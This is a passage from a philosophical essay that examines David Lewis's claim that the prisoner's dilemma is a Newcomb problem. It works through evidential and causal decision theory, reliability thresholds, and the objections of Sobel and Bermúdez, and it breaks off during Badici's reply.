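# Is the prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem? Objections to David Lewis's claim

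## The two problems and Lewis's argument that they are one

The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are puzzles about rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. In Newcomb's problem, one person chooses which boxes to take after a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and put money in them accordingly. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same, and that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, calls this the one-problem thesis. Critics have objected to the correlation it requires between the two choices, the beliefs it requires the players to have, and its comparison of a predictor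 with a player.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, with enough evidence to convict them only of something minor, and an officer offers each the same plea bargain. In the version in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox* (Collins 2022), the suspects serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Each entry in the table below gives the row prisoner's years first.

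| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". T (temptation) is the payoff to a player who defects alone, R (reward) the payoff to each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) the payoff to each when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) the payoff to a player who cooperates alone. Any two-player game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of Stanford psychologists to understand.

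One option *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world. For each prisoner, the relevant state is what the partner does. A prisoner who confesses serves no years instead of one if the partner stays silent, and five instead of ten if the partner confesses. So confessing dominates, both prisoners confess, and they serve five years each when they would have served one if both had stayed silent.

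### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this. Since the agent gets the opaque box either way, the only decision is whether to take the $1,000 as well.

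| | Prediction: declines | Prediction: takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline the thousand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take the thousand** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking the thousand dominates declining it, by exactly $1,000 in each column. But people who take the thousand nearly always find the other box empty. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected values for an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is right. Declining is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. In 1974, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's tally of the letters readers sent after the puzzle ran in *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking only the opaque box and 37 favored taking both. The other writers proposed cheating or thought the set-up impossible.

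The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates how dominance reasoning can go wrong. A student reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning applies only when the states are independent of the choice, but they disagree about which kind of independence is required.

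Evidential decision theorists use dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the agent's choice. If choosing an option is evidence about which state obtains, they choose the option with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on choosing it. This is the 95% calculation, which favours declining. Causal decision theorists consider what an option would bring about and ignore mere correlation between the choice and the state. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box, so they give the million the same probability q whether the agent takes or declines. Declining is then worth 1,000,000 × q, and taking is worth 1,000 more, whatever the value of q.

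In his letter to *Scientific American*, Nozick describes a case meant to show the appeal of the causal view. A man does not know which of two men is his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also produces a bent for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick plausibly calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". He also concedes that resemblance to a clear case is not enough to settle an unclear one, since whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also change the right answer.

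### From the predictor to the other prisoner

Lewis starts by making the trappings of the two stories match. Each prisoner sits in front of a transparent box with $1,000 in it, and may reach out and take it. Lewis calls this "ratting", a name he picked because he thinks it rational. Prisoners who decline get nothing for declining, but their partners each receive $1,000,000 in an opaque box. With the row prisoner's money first, the outcomes are these:

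| | Partner declines | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **Take** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is nothing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The first figures in each cell, taken alone, are the same as the payoffs in Newcomb's matrix.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the million with m and the thousand with t, and remarks that any prisoner's dilemma of this simple kind can be put in the same form. That is right if only the order of the payoffs matters. But in Lewis's version, unlike in many prisoner's dilemmas, a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the partner does. Collins's prisoner, by contrast, saves one year by confessing if his partner stays silent and five if his partner confesses. Lewis still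 tells his version as a prison story, in which each prisoner faces a long sentence and a short one, to be served consecutively, and can buy his way out of the long one for a million and the short one for a thousand.

He then describes one prisoner's position in the first person, in three clauses. In paraphrase:

- (1) Someone offers me a thousand, which I can take or leave.
- (2) I may get a million as well, but nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
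- (3) The million comes to me if and only if you leave your thousand.

Someone standing in front of Newcomb's boxes could assert the first two clauses unchanged. Only the third is different:

- (3') The million comes to me if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand.

Whether the two problems are one depends on whether that difference matters to the person choosing. Lewis loosens (3') step by step, each time dropping a condition he thinks is irrelevant to the decision, until (3) is an instance of what remains.

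Lewis first drops the requirement that the prediction come in advance, since we say that a new theory "predicts" observations made long before it. He says that clause (2), the causal independence of the million from the choice, is what matters in Newcomb's problem. Filling the box beforehand is a vivid way to secure that independence, but not the only way. He notes that Nozick had already seen this and that nobody had disputed it. Some of Gardner's correspondents did care about timing. They would one-box if the predictor made the forecast after they had begun to think the problem over, and two-box if it came earlier. But their reason was that their deliberation might influence the later forecast, so their concern was with clause (2).

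Next Lewis drops the predictor. A computer could run some process and send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, and the agent's decision would be the same even if nobody anywhere drew a conclusion about what the agent will do. That leaves:

- (3'') The million comes to me if and only if a certain potentially predictive process, running before, during or after my choice, has the outcome that could warrant predicting that I leave my thousand.

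The best process of this kind is simulation. Make a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and see what it does. So (3'') has a special case:

- (3''') The million comes to me if and only if my replica leaves his thousand.

Lewis allows many kinds of replica, including an atom-for-atom copy, a working 1:148 scale model, and a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Replicas vary in reliability, but even a poor one may have some predictive power. The most readily available kind is another person in the same predicament, such as the prisoner in the next cell. Replacing "my replica" with "you" in (3''') gives clause (3) of the original prisoner's dilemma.

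Lewis's proof shows that the prisoner's dilemma and the standard Newcomb story both satisfy (1), (2) and (3''), so the dilemma is a version of a broadened Newcomb problem. It does not show that every Newcomb problem involves a second prisoner, and in his title Lewis claims only what he proves. When he calls the two "one and the same problem", he is making a stronger claim about them as puzzles about rationality, which depends on the further claim that people disagree about both for the same reasons.

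### How reliable the replica has to be

The last step requires giving up one more feature of the usual Newcomb story, the predictor's near-perfect record, because a stranger in the next cell is far less reliable. Lewis justifies this by calculating how little reliability the puzzle needs.

Let A be the agent's confidence that the prediction is right given that the agent takes the thousand, and B the same confidence given that the agent declines. When the process is a replica's decision, these are the agent's confidence that the two will match, given each choice. An agent who declines gets the million just when the prediction is right, so declining is worth 1,000,000 × B. An agent who takes gets the thousand for certain and the million only when the prediction is wrong, so taking is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − A). Evidential theorists will therefore decline if and only if

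1,000,000 × B > 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − A).

Divide through by a million and write r for the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The condition becomes A + B > 1 + r, or

(A + B)/2 > (1 + r)/2.

Lewis calls the left-hand side the *average estimated reliability*. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. When A and B are equal, the evidential expected values near the threshold look like this:

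| A = B | Decline | Take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

At 0.6, the evidential theorist declines the thousand and expects $199,000 more by doing so. At 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, the evidential theorist takes the thousand. Causal theorists take it in all three rows.

Only the average of A and B matters because the condition A + B > 1 + r depends on the difference between two probabilities of getting the million. That probability is B given that the agent declines the thousand and 1 − A given that the agent takes it. The condition holds when B exceeds 1 − A by more than r, which here is a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose a prisoner thinks the partner is almost sure to take the thousand, so that A is 0.99 and B is only 0.02. The average is 0.505. Declining has an expected value of $20,000 and taking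 has one of $11,000, so the two theories conflict, even though the prisoner thinks that the partner is 98% likely to take the thousand if the prisoner declines it.

Many of the one-boxers who wrote to *Scientific American* had already worked out that they would leave the thousand if the predictor was right with a probability of at least .5005. Lewis saw that this threshold is low enough for an ordinary fellow prisoner to qualify as a predictor.

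The threshold of 0.5005 is so low because a million is so much more than a thousand. Badici gives a Newcomb matrix with $1,100 in the opaque box and $1,000 in the transparent one, where r is about 0.91 and the threshold rises to 0.9545. With Collins's prison sentences, staying silent has the better expected result only if the two decisions match with a probability above about 71%. A simple average of the two reliabilities doesn't work for these sentences, because confessing saves a different amount depending on what the other prisoner does. The condition is 5A + 9B > 10, so reliability given silence counts for more. The dominance argument is unaffected, since it needs only the order of the payoffs, but the 0.5005 figure depends on Lewis's choice of prizes and doesn't apply to prisoner's dilemmas in general.

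### Two senses of "Newcomb problem"

In his sixth footnote, Lewis considers pairs of prisoners who fall short of the threshold, which can happen because the partners are unlike each other, because both tend to choose at random, or because the payoffs make r high. Ratting is then rational on any conception of rationality, so the conceptions do not clash. But he adds that one could fairly count even such a "non-problem" as a version of Newcomb's problem, because clauses (1), (2) and (3'') still hold of it.

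"Newcomb problem" can mean any decision that fits the three clauses, or only one in which the two theories also recommend different choices. Lewis can claim that every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in the first sense. In the second sense, he can claim this only of dilemmas in which the players think they are similar enough, given the stakes, for the theories to recommend different choices.

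Badici defends Lewis in the structural sense and treats the demand for conflict as a stipulation that Lewis need not accept. This dismisses the demand a little too quickly, because Lewis himself opens by describing the two puzzles as "disagreements between two conceptions" of rationality, and where the conceptions agree, there is no disagreement for the two puzzles to share. The structural sense is also too easy to satisfy. If two prisoners both choose at random, neither one's choice is evidence of the other's, and it is a stretch to call it even potentially predictive. Lewis never says how much predictive power clause (3'') requires, and the footnote suggests that he would accept none.

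### What Lewis wanted from the result

Lewis cites several predecessors who connected the two problems. Nozick's 1969 paper included a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, presented the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem, in which both players are assumed to be predictable. Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 that cooperation can be rational between partners who are alike in being rational. Lewis replies that partners may equally be alike in being irrational, and he adds that the likeness can be slight.

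Lewis was himself a two-boxer. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* describes one-boxers as people who see a choice between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers hold that nobody in that position has any choice about the million. Lewis takes the thousand however reliable the predictor is, and he rats however certain the prisoners are that they will decide alike. His reason in both cases is that taking the thousand makes the agent a thousand better off and doesn't affect whether the agent gets the million. People who decline the thousand also have the same reason in both cases, which is that those who decline will probably turn out to have got their million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an argument for two-boxing that carries over easily to the prisoner's dilemma. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well will advise taking the thousand, whatever the box contains.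 A friend who had overheard the other prisoner's decision would give a prisoner the same advice.

Lewis used the thesis against philosophers who refused to discuss Newcomb's problem because they thought nobody should trust intuitions about "goofball cases" so remote from real decisions. He answers that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", and that they are Newcomb problems. If so, anyone who wants a theory of ordinary choice has to take a side. This answer requires the second, more demanding sense of "Newcomb problem", because a prisoner's dilemma in which both theories recommend ratting doesn't force anyone to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more guarded claim that the players' expected similarity of thought produces a conflict between the theories in *some* realistic prisoner's dilemmas. With a thousand set against a million, almost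 any suspicion that the players are alike is enough to produce the conflict. With Collins's sentences, a prisoner has to be fairly confident that the partner will decide the same way, and Lewis does not try to show how often people in real dilemmas are that confident.

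## Sobel: only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems

A prisoner can be confident that their partner will decide the same way without thinking that the two decisions are connected. Jordan Howard Sobel based his reply to Lewis on this possibility in a 1985 chapter, *Not Every Prisoner's Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. According to Badici, Sobel thinks Lewis is "not quite right", because only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems.

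### Matching and evidence

Sobel allows that both problems can arise when the players have only modest confidence in a match, but he argues from extreme cases, which he calls near-certainty problems. In all of these, the payoffs have the usual order, T > R > P > S, and the agent's choice has no effect on the other player's choice or on the prediction. Near-certainty dilemmas and near-certainty Newcomb problems differ in which probabilities must be high. Here pr(x/y) is the probability of x given y, and a prediction of taking counts as "the other takes".

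- Near-certainty prisoner's dilemma: pr(the two choices match) ≈ 1.
- Near-certainty Newcomb problem: pr(the other takes/I take) ≈ 1 and pr(the other declines/I decline) ≈ 1.

The two probabilities in the Newcomb condition are A and B from Lewis's calculation. Sobel also requires that declining have the higher "news value", his name for the quantity that evidential theorists maximize, but this is nearly always true when A and B are both close to 1.

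The probability of a match is an average of A and B, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each choice is:

pr(match) = pr(I take) × A + pr(I decline) × B.

If A and B are both close to 1, any weighted average of them is too, so the Newcomb condition implies the dilemma condition. The converse is false, because if an agent is almost sure to take the thousand, B has almost no weight in the average, and a match can be nearly certain even if B is tiny.

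Sobel's example of a case that meets both conditions is a pair of psychological twins, who think so much alike that they almost certainly make the same decision. A twin who expected to take the thousand and then declined it would conclude that the other had probably declined as well.

For a case that meets only the dilemma condition, imagine a prisoner who has more or less made up his mind and is 99% sure that he will take the thousand. He has also seen his partner's file, which records that the partner has ratted on everyone he was ever arrested with. So he is 99% sure that the partner will take, on grounds that have nothing to do with himself. His probabilities for the four outcomes are:

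| | Partner takes | Partner declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Take** | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| **Decline** | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

A match is 98% likely, but B, the probability that the partner declines given that the prisoner does, is only 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. If the prisoner surprised himself by declining, he would still expect his partner to take. With Lewis's prizes, declining has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and taking has an expected value of $11,000, so evidential and causal theorists agree that he should take the thousand.

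The result doesn't depend on the 99% figure. If the two choices are independent and the partner takes with probability p, then A is p and B is 1 − p, so their average, which is Lewis's average estimated reliability, is 0.5. The theories conflict only when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is above 0.5 for any positive r. Lewis's formula therefore handles Sobel's case correctly, because it uses A and B rather than the overall probability of a match. Even if the prisoners will almost certainly do the same thing, it doesn't follow that the theories conflict in their case.

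But raising B from 0.01 to 0.02 is enough to bring the theories into conflict, even though B is still far from 1. The modified example is a near-certainty dilemma that fails Sobel's definition of a near-certainty Newcomb problem but is still a Newcomb problem in the demanding sense. With prizes like Lewis's, the conflict disappears only if the choices are independent or very nearly so.

The same ambiguity affects the predictor's record in Newcomb's problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) notes that in 1975 Isaac Levi took the predictor's accuracy to be the overall share of correct predictions, and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Suppose that 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, but A is 1, B is 0, and their average is 0.5. Neal replies that we should require accuracy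 given each choice, because that measures the predictor's skill. This is sensible, and it locates the asymmetry that Sobel found. People who set Newcomb's problem stipulate that the predictor has some skill, but people who set a prisoner's dilemma don't have to stipulate anything about how the prisoners' choices are related.

### Replies on Lewis's behalf

Badici accepts that some near-certainty dilemmas are not near-certainty Newcomb problems, but denies that this hurts Lewis. On his reading, a partner is a good replica because he reasons as the prisoner does, whereas two decisions can match for other reasons. If Sobel had defined near-certainty by similarity of reasoning, his two conditions would have been equivalent. Sobel's prisoner and his partner are poor replicas of each other, and Lewis never said that every dilemma involves good replicas.

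This is a fair reading of Lewis, but similar reasoning is not enough to make A and B both high. Suppose two calculators of the same model each give a wrong answer one time in a hundred because of a random glitch. They work in the same way and agree about 98% of the time, but when one is wrong, the other is still 99% likely to be right. If the errors came from a design fault instead, a wrong answer on one would be a strong sign of a wrong answer on the other.

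One choice is evidence about another only if the agent is unsure of something that bears on both. A prisoner who knows that he and his partner both reason by dominance, and whose only worry is a slip by one of them that has no bearing on the other, is like someone with the glitchy calculators. Sobel seems to have seen this, since he says it matters "why each prisoner is convinced" that the other thinks as he does.

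Christoph Schmidt-Petri objects instead, in a footnote to a 2005 article, that Sobel wrongly treats reliability as primitive. Judging by the calculators, the source of reliability does seem to matter. But the objection doesn't undermine Sobel's example, because evidential theorists put only A and B into their calculation, and for independent choices these average 0.5 whatever explains them.

The remaining issue is Lewis's footnote. If a case counts as a version of Newcomb's problem even when the two theories recommend the same choice, Sobel's prisoner is not a counterexample to Lewis's claim. But that prisoner can ignore the dispute between the theories.

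### How the payoffs move the threshold

Whether the theories conflict also depends on the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the evidential expected values for any prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating is worth B × R + (1 − B) × S, and defecting is worth (1 − A) × T + A × P. Rearranged, cooperating comes out ahead when

B(R − S) + A(T − P) > T − S.

If the other's choice is equally reliable evidence either way, so that A and B are both q, the condition becomes

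q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half. The threshold is closer to one half when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R − P) is larger relative to the gap between the best and worst outcomes (T − S).

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | T − S | R − P | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 1,001,000 | 999,000 | 0.5005 |
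| Badici's prison terms: 0, 1, 9 and 10 years | 10 | 8 | 0.556 |
| Collins's prison terms: 0, 1, 5 and 10 years | 10 | 4 | 0.714 |
| A common textbook choice: 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.714 |
| Badici's boxes: $2,100, $1,100, $1,000, $0 | 2,100 | 100 | 0.9545 |

Lewis's matrix is a special case in which T − R = P − S, so R − S = T − P and A and B count equally. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is 3B + 4A > 5, which gives more weight to A, the reliability given defection. Collins's prison sentences give more weight to B, the reliability given cooperation.

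The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more everyday dilemma that shares Lewis's special structure. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. If Bill's cap is worth twice as much to Rose as her own, the threshold is 0.75. If it is worth only 10% more to her, the proportions are those of Badici's boxes and the threshold is 0.9545. Many ordinary exchanges are worth making for a gain of about 10%, while very few offer the thousandfold gain in Lewis's version.

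### Do people take their own choice as evidence?

Choices can be correlated even between strangers, because a player who has no idea how people behave in a game can treat his own choice as a sample of one. Suppose he thinks that every rate of cooperation in the population, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, he should think his partner two-thirds likely to cooperate if he cooperates, and one-third likely if he defects. A and B are then both about 0.667. These values are high enough to produce a conflict under Lewis's prizes and Badici's prison terms, but not under Collins's or under Rose's cap at twice the value.

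People do seem to predict others from themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes studied a prisoner's dilemma that players may decline to play, for a payoff of zero. Sitting out makes sense for anyone who expects the other player to defect. In their 1993 experiments, people who intended to cooperate did better when they had this option, and people who intended to defect generally did worse. Orbell and Dawes argue that players who chose to play expected cooperation because they tended to cooperate themselves, and were not especially good at reading their opponents.

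Other experimenters asked players what they expected the other player to do. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2024) reviews two experiments by Croson in which players' choices correlated with their predictions at 0.48 and 0.30. In the first, 55% of the players who had made a prediction cooperated, and 45% predicted cooperation. Together with the correlation, these figures imply that about two-thirds of the cooperators predicted cooperation, compared with about a fifth of the defectors. If we take these proportions as B and 1 − A respectively, the average reliability is about 0.74, a little above the threshold for Collins's sentences.

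But that treatment mixes up two comparisons. The experiments compare different people and find that cooperators expect more cooperation than defectors do. A and B belong to one person, who compares what to expect of the partner after cooperating and after defecting. Cooperators might be trusting people who like to repay cooperation with cooperation. Each person's opinion of the partner could stay the same whatever they chose, and the group would still show the same correlation.

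An experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gets closer, because it varies what the same player knows. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of reconstructed psychology experiments, describes the design. Eighty Princeton undergraduates each played 40 one-shot games. Six of these were prisoner's dilemmas that came up in three versions, with the opponent's choice unknown, known to be defection, or known to be cooperation. This produced 444 sets of three answers. Busemeyer and colleagues report the results alongside a replication from 2006:

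| Opponent's choice | Cooperated, 1992 | Cooperated, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 37% | 34% |
| Known to be defection | 3% | 9% |
| Known to be cooperation | 16% | 16% |

A quarter of the time in the original experiment, the player defected against both a known defector and a known cooperator but cooperated when the opponent's choice was unknown. People who follow dominance never do this, but evidential reasoners might. Once they know what the opponent has done, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, so they defect. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, add that a taste for reciprocity doesn't fit the result either, because reciprocators should cooperate most with people who have already cooperated.

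Daley and Sadowski model such a player as acting as if there is a probability α that the opponent will match the player's choice, and a probability 1 − α that the opponent's choice is independent. In Lewis's notation α is B − (1 − A), which must exceed r for the theories to conflict in his game. So with Lewis's prizes, a player whose α is just over 0.001 would cooperate. Daley and Sadowski consider this way of thinking a cognitive error, but note that it leads to the same choices as evidential reasoning in the games they study.

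*HumanStudy-Bench* reports that Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a computerized Newcomb problem, and that a majority took one box. They explained both results by saying that people who are uncertain often fail to think through what they would do in each case, and so miss the advantage of defecting or of taking both boxes. They also described some people as "quasi-magical" thinkers, who "act as if they erroneously believe that their action influences the outcome" without really believing it (quoted in Hammond 2008, *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*).

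If people cooperate because they haven't thought the cases through, their cooperation is little evidence about A and B. Some of Croson's other results support that explanation. When players first had to predict the opponent's move, cooperation fell from 77.5% to 55% in one experiment and from 62.5% to 42.5% in the other. An evidential reasoner has no obvious reason to defect more after making a prediction, since a guess leaves the opponent's choice as uncertain as before. But a player who had not considered the opponent's options might well defect once asked to predict the opponent's move.

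If people treat the two problems alike, those who cooperate in the dilemma should also tend to one-box. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reviews the studies and calls the results mixed. Shafir and Tversky found a strong correlation, Toplak and Stanovich failed to find one, and Goldberg and colleagues got one result of each kind. The review also cites several studies in which people cooperated more with those similar to them. This is what one would expect if similarity raises A and B, but people may also just be kinder to others like themselves. Actual twins cooperate more often than strangers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no suggestion that they do so because of the reasoning in dispute.

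The experiments make it plausible that many people see their own choice as a clue to the other player's. They don't establish how strong people think the clue is, or whether they would still see it as a clue after careful thought.

### What else the player knows

José Luis Bermúdez argued in a 2018 chapter, *Does Newcomb's Problem Really Exist?*, that Newcomb's problem would not arise in realistic cases. Gallow sets out the reasoning in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the volume that contains the chapter. Before deciding, a sensible agent can collect whatever information is readily available about what was predicted. The agent then learns nothing more about the prediction by choosing. The probability of each state S given an act A therefore equals the probability of S, so evidential and causal theorists use the same probabilities and give the same advice.

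Gallow expects this to surprise readers, and offers two cases that look like everyday Newcomb problems. A voter who goes to the polls gets evidence that people like her are going too, although her own vote will almost certainly change nothing. A Calvinist who resists temptation gets evidence of being among the saved, although God settled the matter long ago. Bermúdez agrees that people face these choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems. He reserves the name for decisions in which evidential and causal decision theory conflict, and he thinks the agent's other information prevents the conflict.

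Gallow relates the argument to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" from 1982. In that defence, an inner state causes both an act and whatever the act is correlated with. An agent who can feel that state, as one feels a tickle, gets all the relevant evidence from the feeling, so the act adds none. Eells used this to defend evidential decision theory, which then recommends the same act as causal decision theory. Bermúdez uses similar reasoning to deny that real Newcomb problems exist.

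He also challenged anyone who disagrees to describe a decision problem in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the conditional probabilities it needs. Neal responds by describing a predictor who examines people before they choose, perhaps noting their age, grades and brain measurements, and who relies on ordinary statistical patterns. This requires only existing technology. Crucially, nothing the participants know about themselves should change how likely they think the prediction is to be right, given each choice. That includes private facts, such as having hated a decision theory course, and even an initial leaning towards one box that they notice while deliberating. Neal requires this condition to hold only approximately. A small remaining correlation can be enough, depending on the prizes.

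Extending the sample-of-one calculation gives an estimate of how much information removes the conflict. Suppose the player has seen what n earlier players did. His own choice is one observation among n + 1, and by Laplace's rule it shifts his estimate of the partner's cooperation by 1/(n + 3). In games with Lewis's special structure, the theories conflict as long as this shift exceeds r. If the prize is a million and the sacrifice a thousand, he must see 997 other people's choices to remove the conflict. If the prize is only ten times the sacrifice, seven are enough. If it is twice the sacrifice, as with Rose's cap, the theories don't conflict even when he has seen no earlier choices.

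Bermúdez has a good case about strangers who play for ordinary stakes and are linked only by a general tendency that they could look up or observe. His case is much weaker for Sobel's psychological twins, the players who come closest to being certain that they will match. The twins share a way of deliberating, and neither can check in advance how the deliberation will come out, because finishing it is the same thing as making the choice. A twin who notices an early leaning still doesn't know the outcome, since both twins may change their minds for the same reason.

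## Bermúdez: a player sure of matching is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma

According to Sobel, his psychological twins are in a prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem at the same time. José Luis Bermúdez thinks nobody can be in both. In a 2013 article in the journal *Analysis*, as Badici reconstructs it, Bermúdez argues that a prisoner faces a Newcomb problem only if he is highly confident that he and his partner are alike, and that a prisoner with that much confidence is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

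### What Lewis's last step requires

Lewis's clause (3) says that I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand. He treats this as a special case of (3''), in which the million depends on a potentially predictive process. Bermúdez abbreviates the statements involved:

- α: I will receive the million.
- δ: You do not take your thousand.
- γ: A certain potentially predictive process has an outcome that could warrant predicting that I do not take mine.

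With ↔ for "if and only if", clause (3) is α ↔ δ and Newcomb's clause is α ↔ γ. To get from one to the other, Lewis needs δ ↔ γ, meaning that you leave your thousand if and only if the process indicates that I will leave mine. Bermúdez thinks this holds only if you are similar enough to me to be a reliable replica. That same similarity makes me a reliable replica of you.

He then objects that Lewis ignores what the players know. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent knows that the million depends on the prediction, and without that knowledge would have no reason to leave the thousand. Bermúdez writes C*p*(…) for "player *p* is highly confident that …". Newcomb's agent satisfies C*p*(α ↔ γ). A prisoner satisfies C*p*(α ↔ δ) because he knows the rules of the game, but he also needs C*p*(δ ↔ γ) to be in the same position as Newcomb's agent. This part of the reasoning is sound, because a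 prisoner who is certain of the rules is exactly as confident of α ↔ γ as he is of δ ↔ γ.

Bermúdez concludes that a prisoner's dilemma can be a Newcomb problem only if the players know they are "sufficiently similar for each to serve as a simulation of the other".

### Two of the four outcomes disappear

Suppose a prisoner has that knowledge and is almost sure that his partner will do whatever he does. With Lewis's prizes, he expects either that both will decline and get a million each, or that both will take and get a thousand each. He doesn't seriously expect to take the thousand and get the million as well, or to decline and get nothing. Bermúdez says that a player who thinks these last two outcomes "to all intents and purposes impossible" can't believe that he is in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a real one the players take all four outcomes seriously.

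The objection has some intuitive force. The two missing outcomes, defecting alone and cooperating alone, make defection tempting and cooperation risky. Without them, the prisoner seems to face an easy choice between a million and a thousand.

If Bermúdez is right, Lewis's claim fails whether or not the players are sure of matching. Players who are sure are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and players who are unsure do not face a Newcomb problem. This is much stronger than Sobel's claim that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems, and Badici remarks that Sobel would probably reject the second part of the argument.

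### The symmetry argument for cooperation

Bermúdez returned to the subject in 2015, in a chapter of Peterson's collection *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, where he connects it with the symmetry argument for cooperation. That argument also removes the two mismatched outcomes. It runs as follows:

1. The two players are in the same position and are equally rational.
2. If reason recommends an option to one of them, it recommends the same option to the other.
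3. So they will either both cooperate or both defect.
4. Each does better if both cooperate.
5. So it is rational to cooperate.

The game theorist Ken Binmore, in his review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, calls this the "Symmetry Fallacy" and says that the psychologist Anatol Rapoport invented it. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) compares such reasoning to his mother's question when he misbehaved: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He thought it would be bad if everybody did, but his behavior wasn't going to make anyone else misbehave. Binmore finds the same mistake in Kant's categorical imperative and in Spinoza's claim that if reason recommended treachery to one man in danger of death, it would recommend it to all men. He allows that what everybody else is doing is sometimes a very good reason to do the same, as when choosing which side of the road to drive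 on.

The mistake in the symmetry argument comes between steps 4 and 5. Step 3 limits which pairs of choices two rational players could make, but neither player chooses a pair. Each chooses one move, and defecting is better for each whatever the other does. So if defecting is rational, it is rational for both, which is all that step 2 requires. Nothing in the argument shows that if one player cooperated instead, the other would too.

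Evidential decision theorists can avoid this mistake by saying only that my cooperating would be a sign that my partner has cooperated, not that it would make him cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this more modest version, in which my partner is more likely to cooperate if I do, even if he is not a perfect replica. Answering it requires arguing that such a sign is no reason to act, which means taking a side in Newcomb's problem.

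Lewis accepts causal decision theory, so he rejects the conclusion of the symmetry argument, and its flaws don't count against him. He needs the prisoners' similarity only to explain why causal and evidential decision theory disagree about what they should do.

### Does the player need to be so confident?

Badici's main reply is that Bermúdez misreads the words "a certain potentially predictive process". Bermúdez treats them as picking out a process that the partner's choice must then agree with. Badici reads them as saying that some such process exists:

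For some potentially predictive process, I receive the million if and only if its outcome could warrant predicting that I decline.

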